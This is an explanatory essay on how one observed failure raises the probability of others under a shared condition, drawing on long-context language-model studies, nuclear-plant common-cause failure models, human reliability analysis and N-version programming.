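# Inferring unobserved failures from observed ones under shared operating conditions

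## What one failure says about the next

A system that fails at one task under an unusual circumstance, such as a very long input, glare on a camera or a faulty server, usually has other tasks to perform under the same circumstance. The failure is evidence that it may fail at those too. Reliability engineers have to consider this in machines with backup parts, because a backup pump is little help if one flood stops both pumps. AI developers have to consider it because they can test only some of what a model does, and only in some settings. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use.

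Suppose a company's office assistant runs on a language model. An employee pastes in a supply contract of several hundred pages and asks who pays for late delivery, and the assistant names the wrong party. Staff also use the assistant to add up payment schedules in inputs just as long, and the company relies on it to refuse help with fraud and to direct employees in distress to a crisis line. Nobody has tested any of these behaviors on inputs of that length. The company now has some reason to trust them less than before, and how much less depends on why the assistant got the clause wrong.

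### Conditions, causes and cascades

An *operating condition* is a circumstance in which a system runs, such as input length, that can affect several of its behaviours at once. *Severity* is how strongly the condition affects a given system. A tester can measure input length directly but has to infer its severity from the system's failures. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave several models multi-step tasks followed by long stretches of filler. At 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of random filler, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks had fallen from 80% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's had fallen to zero, so the same length was more severe for Grok 4 Fast.

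*Common-cause failures* are two or more failures that have one cause and affect items that "would otherwise be considered independent of one another" (Electropedia, *common cause failures*, 2015). When the items also fail in the same manner, engineers call this a common-mode failure (Electropedia, *common mode failure*, 2014).

In a *cascade*, by contrast, one failure causes the next. *Common Cause Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, excludes cascades by defining common-cause failures as "not consequences of each other". The engineering firm exida, explaining the car-safety standard ISO 26262, describes common-cause failures as parallel and cascades as sequential. The assistant's two errors have a common cause if sheer length weakens both its reading and its addition, but they form a cascade if it misreads the penalty clause and then calculates a penalty from the misreading.

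A condition seldom causes a failure by itself. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, describes a common-cause failure in digital control systems as one in which a specific event triggers a single systematic fault. For the assistant, the fault would be some weakness in the model, and the trigger would be the long contract. A model without that weakness could read the same contract without failing.

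A *dissociation* occurs when one behaviour fails under a condition and another does not. This is evidence against a single cause acting on both.

### A worked example

Let task A be reading the clause and task B be adding up the payments. Suppose a model has a 0.2 chance of being badly affected at this length, in which case each task fails 60% of the time. Otherwise the model is barely affected, and each task fails 5% of the time. Suppose also that the two tasks fail independently, given how badly the model is affected. These numbers are invented. In practice, the 0.2 would have to come from experience with other models at similar lengths.

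Before any test, the probability that B fails is an average over the two severities:

P(B fails) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16

Now A fails. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the model is badly affected:

P(badly affected | A failed) = (0.2 × 0.6) / 0.16 = 0.75

Averaging again with this new weight gives the *conditional failure probability*, the probability that B fails given that A has failed under the same condition:

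P(B fails | A failed) = 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.46

If A had succeeded, the probability that the model is badly affected would have dropped to (0.2 × 0.4) / 0.84, or about 0.10. The probability that B fails would also have been about 0.10. The same procedure can be used to update these probabilities after further results.

| What the tester knows | Probability that the model is badly affected | Probability that B fails |
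|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| A succeeded | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A failed | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| A failed, a third task succeeded | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| A and a third task both failed | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| The model is badly affected | 1 | 0.60 |
| The model is barely affected | 0 | 0.05 |

A failure moves the estimate much further than a success does, because a badly affected model is twelve times as likely as a barely affected one to fail task A, but a bit less than half as likely to pass it. A success on a third task, which is a mild dissociation, partly reverses the increase. However many failures are observed, the estimated probability of failing B cannot exceed 0.60, because even a badly affected model gets B right 40% of the time.

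The bottom two rows of the table hold whatever happened to A. Once the tester knows the severity, A's result adds nothing about B. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in *The Direction of Time* (1956), said that a common cause with this property "screens off" its effects from each other. In symbols, with S for the severity:

P(A fails and B fails | S) = P(A fails | S) × P(B fails | S)

Without S the equation breaks down. The two tasks fail together with probability 0.074, nearly three times the 0.0256 that independent failures would give.

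Reichenbach's own example has the same structure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives numbers for it. The leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre troupe tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The food is bad one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. Yet when both are ill, the probability that the food was bad is 0.877, not 1. Reichenbach's principle supports the conclusion that some common cause links the two illnesses in general, but doesn't establish that the cause was at work on a given night. The same limit applies to the company and its contract.

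Because severity screens off one failure from another, a tester who can measure severity directly learns more from doing so than from collecting more failures, provided the measure is fine enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a coarse version of a common cause generally leaves some correlation between its effects. Suppose the "badly affected" models are really two groups of equal size, one failing each task 90% of the time and the other 30%, so that the average is still 60%. A tester who knows only that a model is badly affected would have to raise the estimate for B from 0.60 to 0.75 after A fails. A second common cause has a similar effect. If the contract is a poor scan as well as a long one, failures in reading and addition can remain correlated among contracts of equal length.

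### Four checks before relying on the estimate

The jump from 0.16 to 0.46 rests on assumptions that a real failure may not meet. For one, the clause may have been hard for the model in a contract of any length. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid one clause in each of 119 real contracts and had six language models choose among four versions of what it provided. Predicting a hidden clause is a different task from reading a visible one, but the pattern of errors is still relevant. Accuracy was unrelated to the length of the contract. The models were right 93.6% of the time when the clause followed the usual market or legal default, but only 59.8% of the time when it departed from it. (Arbel and Hoffman used a model to sort the clauses this way, and treat the result as suggestive.) Someone who had seen only one of these errors, in a long contract with an unusual clause,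 could easily have blamed the length.

So the same clause also needs to be tested in a short document. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole experiment on this comparison, posing each problem first in its short form and then with up to 30,000 tokens of filler. Without the comparison, we may overestimate how much one failure raises the probability of another. In the worked example, if task A fails half the time even in a barely affected model, its failure raises the estimate for B only from 0.16 to 0.18.

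Another possibility is that the wrong clause caused the wrong sum. Observed frequencies cannot always show whether it did, because a chain in which A changes an intermediate state and that state changes B produces the same pattern of screening off as a common cause (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An experimenter can find out by planting the first failure. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. With a flawless history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell further, and that additional loss is a cascade. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on a flawless history but still got worse on a faulty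 one. Planted errors did not reduce accuracy in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The effect of a repair depends on whether the errors form a cascade or have a common cause. In a cascade, correcting the misread clause also corrects the sum. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, number each record in a long ledger, and at one step raised the number in its history by ten. The error persisted in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps, again in all 20 runs. If the errors have a common cause, correcting the clause leaves the addition as likely to go wrong as before. The company can find out which case applies by giving the assistant the payment schedule in a fresh session of the same length,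 without the misread clause.

How a failure was noticed also affects how much it should raise the estimate. Suppose the company tried twenty tasks on the long contract, and the clause failure is the one someone reported. A barely affected model that fails each task 5% of the time would still fail at least one of the twenty with probability 0.64, and a badly affected model would almost certainly fail at least one. Learning that at least one of the twenty failed therefore raises the estimated probability of failure on a fresh task only from 0.16 to 0.20. A full record showing how many of the twenty failed would be far more informative.

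Incident logs also distort the relationship between failures. If a session is logged only when A or B fails, then B must have failed in every logged session where A succeeded. Within the log, B fails 46% of the time after A fails and 100% of the time after A succeeds, so B seems less likely to fail when A fails. Causal modellers call entry into the log a collider, because arrows from two causes converge on it in a causal diagram. Looking only at cases where a collider occurred can create a correlation that doesn't exist across all cases, or reverse one that does.

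The last step is to establish whether A and B depend on the same part of the system. The worked example assumed that one severity governs both tasks. If length harms reading but doesn't affect addition, so that B fails 5% of the time in any model, then A's failure doesn't change the probability that B fails.

In Serval's ledger, the model had to number the records, add two integers from each one, and copy out a code. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the numbering went wrong in 20 of 20 runs; without the text it never did. Serval detected no harm to the sums or codes, though on one of the two machines the data were consistent with an increase in errors of up to 62%. Judging the model's addition by its numbering would therefore have greatly underestimated its accuracy.

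Du and colleagues found that with 30,000 tokens of filler, the small model Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 out of 1,000 exam questions exactly, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2%. A model can therefore remember the words of a clause and still fail to use them. The losses also varied by task. When the filler was masked so that the model could not attend to it, Llama lost 50 points on sums of three listed variables and about 20 on school mathematics problems. This gives some reason to worry about the company's payment schedules, but not for every model. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, both long since superseded, kept perfect scores on the same kind of sum with 30,000 tokens of blank space inserted. An ability's *fragility* is how fast it declines relative to the others, and researchers have measured it most closely in compressed models.

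Refusals are harder to predict, because they can rise in one model and fall in another. In tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano refused harmful requests more often as the filler grew, reaching nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens, while Grok 4 Fast refused less often, although both models had become worse at ordinary tasks. The rise in refusals may not be an improvement, because Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. A misread clause is therefore a reason for the company to test refusals at that length, but it doesn't indicate whether the model refuses more or less often.

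### Four correlations that are easy to confuse

Researchers report that failures are "correlated" in at least four senses, and a figure for one cannot stand in for another.

| Correlation between | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The model and the condition | If the assistant misreads a clause, will it also get the sum wrong? |
| Inputs | The model and the task | If it misreads this contract, which other contracts will it misread? |
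| Models | The task and the input | Would a second model catch the mistake? |
| Conditions | The model and the task | If it fails on long contracts, will it also fail on long conversations? |

The worked example concerns the correlation between tasks, which the company needs for its calculation. A table of average scores cannot provide it, because two tasks can each fail 16% of the time whether or not they fail together.

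When inputs are correlated, errors tend to cluster. Fifteen of Arbel and Hoffman's 119 contracts accounted for about 75% of the models' errors. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* contrasts this clustering with failures in a train's steel axles, which break largely independently of one another. Its example is an obstacle detector that is right 99.99% of the time on average but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. High average accuracy doesn't help people who resemble the cases where the detector fails. The company should ask what was unusual about its clause and look for other contracts with the same feature.

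The models' errors on the same contracts were also correlated. All six models missed the same five contracts, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. Six independent readers who each erred on a fifth of the contracts would have less than a one in a hundred chance of all missing even one of the same contracts. Across pairs of models, the correlation of errors averaged 0.54. A second model's agreement is therefore weaker reassurance than it seems, at least on clauses that reverse the usual default, as all five of the shared misses did. This correlation is not evidence about whether any of the models can do arithmetic. *Planning for Mistakes* argues that using one model to check another helps most when the two are largely independent and trained for different tasks.

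Correlation between conditions is the easiest to overlook, since two different conditions may share a name. "Long input", for example, covers conditions that do different amounts of harm. For GPT-4.1-nano, Hadeliya and colleagues found that coherent prose did less harm than random tokens, and that other task descriptions did the most. Filler placed before the task did less harm than filler placed after it. In Du and colleagues' experiments, Llama's score on a programming test fell by 50 points with 30,000 masked tokens and by 19.4 points with the same amount of blank space.

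The assistant's failure to read the contract correctly is only indirect evidence about the company's crisis-line warnings, because one enormous document is a different condition from many messages over a long period. There would be good reason to test the warnings in long sessions even if the assistant had read the contract perfectly. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. It gives the example of a model that correctly mentions a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, eventually gives an answer that violates the safeguards. The severity of the problem can also change. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training and policies improved safe responses in its long-conversation tests by 50% for suicide and self-harm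 and by 16% for harm to others. After such an update, the company would have to repeat its own test of the warnings, separately for each kind.

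## Nuclear plants: rules for failures with a shared cause

The worked example used invented numbers. Nuclear engineers have spent about fifty years trying to get real ones, because a reactor depends on its backups. If one pump fails once in every hundred demands, two pumps will both fail once in ten thousand only if their failures are independent. A 1975 fire at a nuclear plant in Alabama showed that a single cause can disable several backups at once.

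On March 22 of that year, workers at the Browns Ferry plant were resealing a hole in a wall after running new cables through it. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), one of them used a lit candle to check for air leaks and set fire to the temporary polyurethane seal. The room was directly below the control room for two reactors and held cables for their safety systems and for the backups. NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* reports that the fire started at about 12:20, and that about 20 minutes later the controls and instruments of the emergency cooling systems began to behave oddly. The operator shut the reactor down at 12:51. Three minutes later the plant lost electrical boards that powered cooling equipment.

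Nuclear Engineering International reports that circuits in both of the plant's redundant sets of safety equipment were failing, which nobody had expected. Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems and Unit 2 lost most of them (Lochbaum 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). The operators kept Unit 1's core cool with a makeshift arrangement built around a booster pump. Most of this was common-cause failure, but part of it was a cascade. At 1:00 the main steam valves closed automatically, which cut off the steam driving the feedwater pump.

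In 1980 the NRC required plants to separate the cables of a safety system from those of its backup, or to insulate them heavily. About two decades later its inspectors found that many reactors still did not comply, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #98*. So an analyst can't assume that systems are independent just because the rules require it.

### The beta-factor model

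The simplest correction to the multiplication dates from 1975 as well. Let Q be the probability that one pump fails when needed, and let β (beta) be the share of those failures that come from a cause that stops every copy at once. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, each pump's failure probability splits into two parts:

Shared cause: βQ = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

Its own causes: (1 − β)Q = 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

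Both pumps fail if the shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail for reasons of its own:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

If the pumps failed independently, the probability that both fail would be 0.0001. With the shared cause included, dividing the probability that both fail by Q gives the probability that the second pump fails once the first has failed, which is about 0.11 instead of 0.01. The calculation is the same as for the office assistant, except that the bad condition is much rarer and makes failure certain.

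More than nine-tenths of the 0.0011 comes from the shared cause, so a third identical pump barely helps. It lowers the probability of losing everything from 0.0011 to 0.0010, where independence would promise one in a million. To do better, the plant has to move a pump, protect it or buy a different kind. (Different designs can still share a weakness, as separately written programs often do.)

Analysts estimate β by counting recorded failures. Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of shared-cause failures for the NRC, and *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives the criteria for including an event. Two or more components in the same system must fail or degrade from a single shared cause, close enough together in time to make it uncertain whether the system could do its job. Analysts give ambiguous events fractional weights. An event that degraded three components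 without quite disabling them might count as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double and 0.01 of a triple.

From these counts the laboratory calculates *alpha factors*. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, define each one as the fraction of failure events that take out exactly k of m components:

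α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

where n_k is the number of events in which exactly k components failed. An alpha factor counts events, while β counts failed components, so the two differ slightly. Suppose the records for pairs of pumps, with both pumps tested at the same time, show 98 single failures and two double ones. Then α₂ is 2/100, or 0.02, but four of the 102 failed pumps failed together, so β is about 0.04.

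The figure of 0.02 is the general estimate for pairs of components in American plants from 1997 to 2015. The estimate from the 1991 to 2005 data was 0.04. Even with β at 0.04 and Q at 0.01, two pumps fail together about five times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If each pump fails only once in a thousand demands, the ratio rises to about forty.

For groups of three components, Ma and Kvarfordt put the fraction of events that disable exactly two at 0.014 and the fraction that disable all three at 0.005. The beta-factor model cannot represent a shared cause that disables only two, because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. The alpha-factor model can, which is one reason analysts now prefer it.

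α₂ also varies widely around the general figure. For the screens that filter a plant's intake water, it reaches 0.15 when extreme environmental stress clogs them, since a mass of debris in the water is likely to reach neighboring screens. Ma, Zhang and colleagues report that for motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 0.011 over all causes but 0.035 when the cause is environmental. A pump's failure is therefore about three times as strong a warning about its neighbor if the analyst knows that the cause was environmental.

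These estimates are getting harder to make. The database gained 164 shared-cause events in the five years from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for the plants, but it means statisticians must rely on older and more general data. For example, only five plants with pressurized-water reactors have more than one turbine-driven pump in their auxiliary feedwater systems, and those pumps had no shared-cause failures from 2006 to 2020. The published estimate for them therefore differs little from the general estimate the analysts started with.

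### One person, several tasks

The office assistant is one agent doing different jobs, so the plant's human operator is a closer precedent than a pair of pumps, which are copies doing the same job. The standard rules for human operators come from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980; final edition 1983). Their method is called THERP, for Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction.

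Swain and Guttmann start with an example of two neighboring valves that a worker has to reopen after maintenance. The system works if either is open. If the worker forgets each valve once in a hundred times, and always forgets the second after forgetting the first, both stay shut with probability 0.01. Multiplying the two probabilities as if the errors were independent gives 0.0001.

Most pairs of tasks fall between those extremes, so the handbook gives five levels of dependence. N is the probability of failing the second task on its own, and each formula gives the probability of failing it after failing the first. The last two columns use N = 0.001, and the final one assumes that the first task also has a 0.001 probability of failure.

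| Dependence | Formula | Second task fails, given that the first failed | Both tasks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.051 | 0.000051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.144 | 0.00014 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.5005 | 0.0005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five THERP equations have the form a + (1 − a)N, where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The beta-factor model gives almost the same expression for the second pump, with β in place of a. High dependence therefore implies a much stronger link between a person's first and second tasks than American plant records usually show between components.

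The analyst chooses a level of dependence by looking at how close the two tasks are in time and place, and whether the operator thinks of them as one job. Some control rooms have paired switches that an operator normally works with both hands. Someone who forgets one will almost certainly forget the other, so dependence is complete for forgetting. It is not necessarily complete for turning a switch the wrong way, particularly if the two switches turn in opposite directions. When one person checks another's work, similar training and status raise the level. Stress is a common cause that makes errors more likely in every task, and it may also strengthen the dependence between tasks. An analyst who can't decide between two levels should choose the higher one.

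Swain and Guttmann give the example of a man checking his own tax return. If he immediately adds up the same column in the same direction, dependence between the original work and the check is high. If he adds it from bottom to top, dependence is low but not zero, because he could misread a handwritten 3 as an 8 both times. After a day he will have forgotten the arithmetic, and dependence for the sums drops to zero. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misunderstand it again the next day, and dependence stays high or complete. The level of dependence therefore applies to a particular pair of tasks and type of error, and can't be a general score for how careful the man is.

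THERP's rules consider only the task immediately before, so a run of failures raises the estimate for the next task no more than a single failure does. Swain and Guttmann concede that this simplification is not entirely valid. In the worked example, a second failure raised the estimate from 0.46 to 0.59. They also don't try to separate common causes from cascades, because they consider almost all dependence in human performance to be, in a sense, common-cause. This is reasonable for estimating a probability, but less so for deciding what to repair.

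The order of the tasks can matter more than it should. For two tasks with high dependence and basic error probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, the probability that both fail is 0.005 if the less reliable task comes first and 0.0005 if it comes second. The order might well make a difference in a cascade, but it is hard to see why it would with a common cause such as fatigue. The 0.005 is also five times the probability of failing the more reliable task on its own.

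### How good are the numbers?

Swain and Guttmann chose the values of 5%, 15% and 50% for the three middle levels by judgment rather than experiment. They first considered a logarithmic scale, but for two tasks that each had a failure probability of 0.003, low dependence gave a joint probability of 0.00004, which they thought was too small. They also considered dividing the range into quarters, but this put low dependence at about 25%, which they thought was too large a jump from zero dependence. They settled on the present values because the results seemed more realistic, and called them interim. They wrote of the handbook's models and estimates in general that "we hope that others will verify our speculations."

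The largest jump in the table is still the one between zero and low dependence, so low is not a harmless middle choice. For a task with N = 0.001, moving from zero to low multiplies the conditional failure probability by about fifty, while moving from low to moderate multiplies it by less than three. Under low dependence, the second task's failure probability after a first failure never drops below 0.05, however reliable the task is.

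Yang and Park report that analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than forty years. In their own test, student operators started up a simulated reactor. For eight example pairs of actions, they estimated the dependence a at 20% to 100%, all well above THERP's 5% for low dependence. But each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. One of the two 100% estimates comes from a single student who failed the first action and then the second. The list also includes only pairs that failed together at least once, so it can't show how often dependence was absent.

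The baseline is also uncertain. Yang and Park could not measure how often students would fail each action on its own, so they took this rate, N, to be 0.001 from another method. But the students failed the first actions in these pairs between 6% and 33% of the time. In the pair with the lowest estimate, five students failed the first action, and one of the five failed the second. If students fail that second action 20% of the time anyway, the dependence is zero. The experiment gives little reason to think 5% is too high, but it can't yet provide a replacement figure.

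It does offer some early evidence on what creates dependence. Actions in different areas of the display had lower dependence estimates, consistent with the handbook, but being on different pages of the written procedure made no clear difference. Pairs of actions that required different kinds of thinking had higher estimates than those that required the same kind. Yang and Park suggest that a diagnosis and the action that follows from it may be one continuous task.

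Herberger and Boring object that THERP's levels do not cover the range of dependence consistently. Swain and Guttmann also chose to leave out negative dependence, in which one error makes the next less likely. They knew that people often take more care after a mistake, but judged such cases relatively rare in plants. In one of their examples, which comes close to negative dependence, a technician sets up test equipment wrongly, with probability 0.01, and then finds that the first of three instruments seems to need adjusting. When the second seems to need it too, Swain and Guttmann expect him to become suspicious nine times out of ten and recheck his equipment. The probability that all three instruments end up wrong is therefore 0.001, whereas complete dependence throughout would give 0.01. They estimated the nine-in-ten figure directly because the five levels did not fit the case.

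The NRC's later guidance, IDHEAS-DEP, puts more weight on this kind of reasoning. The analyst first identifies how two human failures might be related and whether they are clearly independent or completely dependent. If they are neither, the analyst can make a quick screening estimate or work out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the second. The result still depends largely on the analyst's judgment, but these steps make that judgment easier to inspect.

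Such rules can still be justified because assuming independence is also a judgment, and usually a worse one. For two tasks with N = 0.001, confusing low dependence with high changes the joint probability by a factor of ten. Assuming independence when dependence is high underestimates it by a factor of five hundred, which makes the plant look safer than it is. Swain and Guttmann recommend the handbook's estimates for comparing designs and procedures within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. They tell analysts to replace the estimates with data on how often two tasks fail together where such data exist.

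## Separately built programs and models that fail on the same inputs

A second pump of the same make shares any design flaw of the first, so a plant may buy its backup from another manufacturer. Software engineers have tried the same thing with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification and the system takes the majority answer. This helps only to the extent that the versions fail on different inputs.

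### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a large test of whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a 28th, heavily tested program.

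Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

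The dependence varied widely from pair to pair. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them, although it failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall. Version 24 failed 260 times but never on the same input as any of the nine Virginia programs, which is about what we would expect if their failures were independent.

Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. That error caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

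Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a prominent advocate of the method, and several of his former students blamed the result on a casual classroom process. They argued that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these criticisms in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They mainly argued that counting identical faults can't settle whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested whether failures coincided more often than they would by chance.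 They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs that had rejected independence, which Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues later published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). Knight co-wrote it, but so did John Kelly, one of the critics.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued more convincingly that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the failed programs agree. If their wrong answers differ, the system can at least detect a problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when one is needed has still failed. Which view is right depends on the application. Their 1986 article mentions a Swedish railway system that turns the signals red when its two programs disagree. Stopping a train is usually safe, but an aircraft can't stop in flight.

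Groups of three programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on about 0.00004 of inputs, compared with 0.0007 for a single program. That is roughly a seventeenfold improvement, but the rate would have been about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently. Neither side showed that the method is useless, and Knight and Leveson never said it was. The result comes from one small program written by students, and Knight and Leveson said they didn't know whether it would extend to other programs.

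*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used separately written programs in several aircraft, but Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements. More testing could not easily have settled the question. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates such systems need, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

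### Why different faults cause joint failures

A year before the experiment appeared in full, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had published a model that explains how this can happen. Imagine a large population of programmers who could all write the program. The difficulty of an input, θ (theta), is the share of them whose programs would fail on it. If two programs come from this population at random, both fail on a given input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

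P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the estimate under independence, and the variance is the error in that estimate. Failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult. Difficulty has the same role here as severity had for the office assistant. If an input's difficulty is known, one program's failure on it is no evidence about whether the other program fails.

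Suppose each version has a 0.5 probability of failing on the same 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. The mean difficulty is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so independence would give a joint failure probability of 0.005² = 0.000025. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which is 100 times higher. If the first version fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the probability that the second also fails rises from 0.005 to 0.5.

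A majority vote doesn't help in this example, because each version has a 50% chance of being wrong on a hard input, and so does the majority of any odd number of versions. The table shows what happens as the difficulty of the hard inputs changes.

| Chance that each version fails on the hard 1% | One version fails | Majority of three fails | Majority of three fails, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
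| 10% | 0.0010 | 0.00028 | 0.000003 |
| 50% | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.000075 |
| 60% | 0.0060 | 0.0065 | 0.00011 |

In the last row, voting makes the system slightly worse, even though each version is right 99.4% of the time overall. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they tried several distributions. In one, where the average program fails twice in ten thousand runs, it takes 17 versions to bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

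An input can also cause a failure when very similar inputs do not. Littlewood and colleagues report that Ammann and Knight took inputs that had made the missile programs fail and reran the programs on slightly different ones. Depending on the fault, the program failed again between 0% and 99% of the time. One failure can therefore be strong evidence about similar inputs or almost none, and a tester can easily find out which by changing the input slightly and rerunning the program.

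Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use deliberately different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for the other. With difficulties θ₁ and θ₂, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = (mean of θ₁ × mean of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

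The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. If one method has trouble only with 1% of inputs and the other only with a different 1%, their versions never fail together. Littlewood and Miller proved that this is possible in theory. A developer has to measure whether two real methods have such different weaknesses.

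### Language models that miss the same questions

Few companies wrote several versions of the same program, partly because of the cost. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and people are experimenting with the method again. It is just as easy to ask several language models the same question and compare their answers.

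*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures the *all-wrong rate*, the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. No method that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, can be right on those questions. Chen gave 480 questions from common benchmarks to 15 models, ranging from the strongest of mid-2026 to cheap ones. All 15 were wrong on 16 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model, fitted to the average correlation between the models' errors, predicted a rate of 0.11%.

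That statistical model is a *one-factor Gaussian copula*. A copula describes how several quantities vary together, separately from how each varies on its own. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, set out the version for language models. Each model has a hidden score on each question, and it answers wrongly if the score falls below a cutoff that matches its overall error rate. The score has two parts:

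score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × private part

The shared part can be thought of as how easy the question is, and the private part differs from model to model. Both follow a bell curve, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two models' scores. Even under these assumptions, adding more language models has a limited benefit. If each is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions and ρ is 0.5, the formula Turkmen and colleagues derive implies that the best way of combining any number of them is still wrong on about 12%.

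Chen's thirtyfold gap is too large, as Chen explains, because the prediction of 0.11% used the correlation between the models' right-or-wrong results. ρ is the correlation between their hidden scores, which is higher. In a larger test by Chen, with 67 models and 330 mathematics problems, the correlation between results was 0.53, while the estimated correlation between scores was 0.78. All 67 models failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. Using the correlation between scores raised the copula's prediction from 0.16% to 2.1%, which is still too low by a factor of about 2.5.

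There were only 17 problems that every model got wrong, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the all-wrong rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, and the 90% interval for the gap is 1.7 to 3.4 times. Problems with mistakes in their answer keys would also be counted as ones every model got wrong, and even a few would matter among 17. On 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed on five, about three times as many as predicted. This gives some support from a different kind of task, but it is based on even fewer cases.

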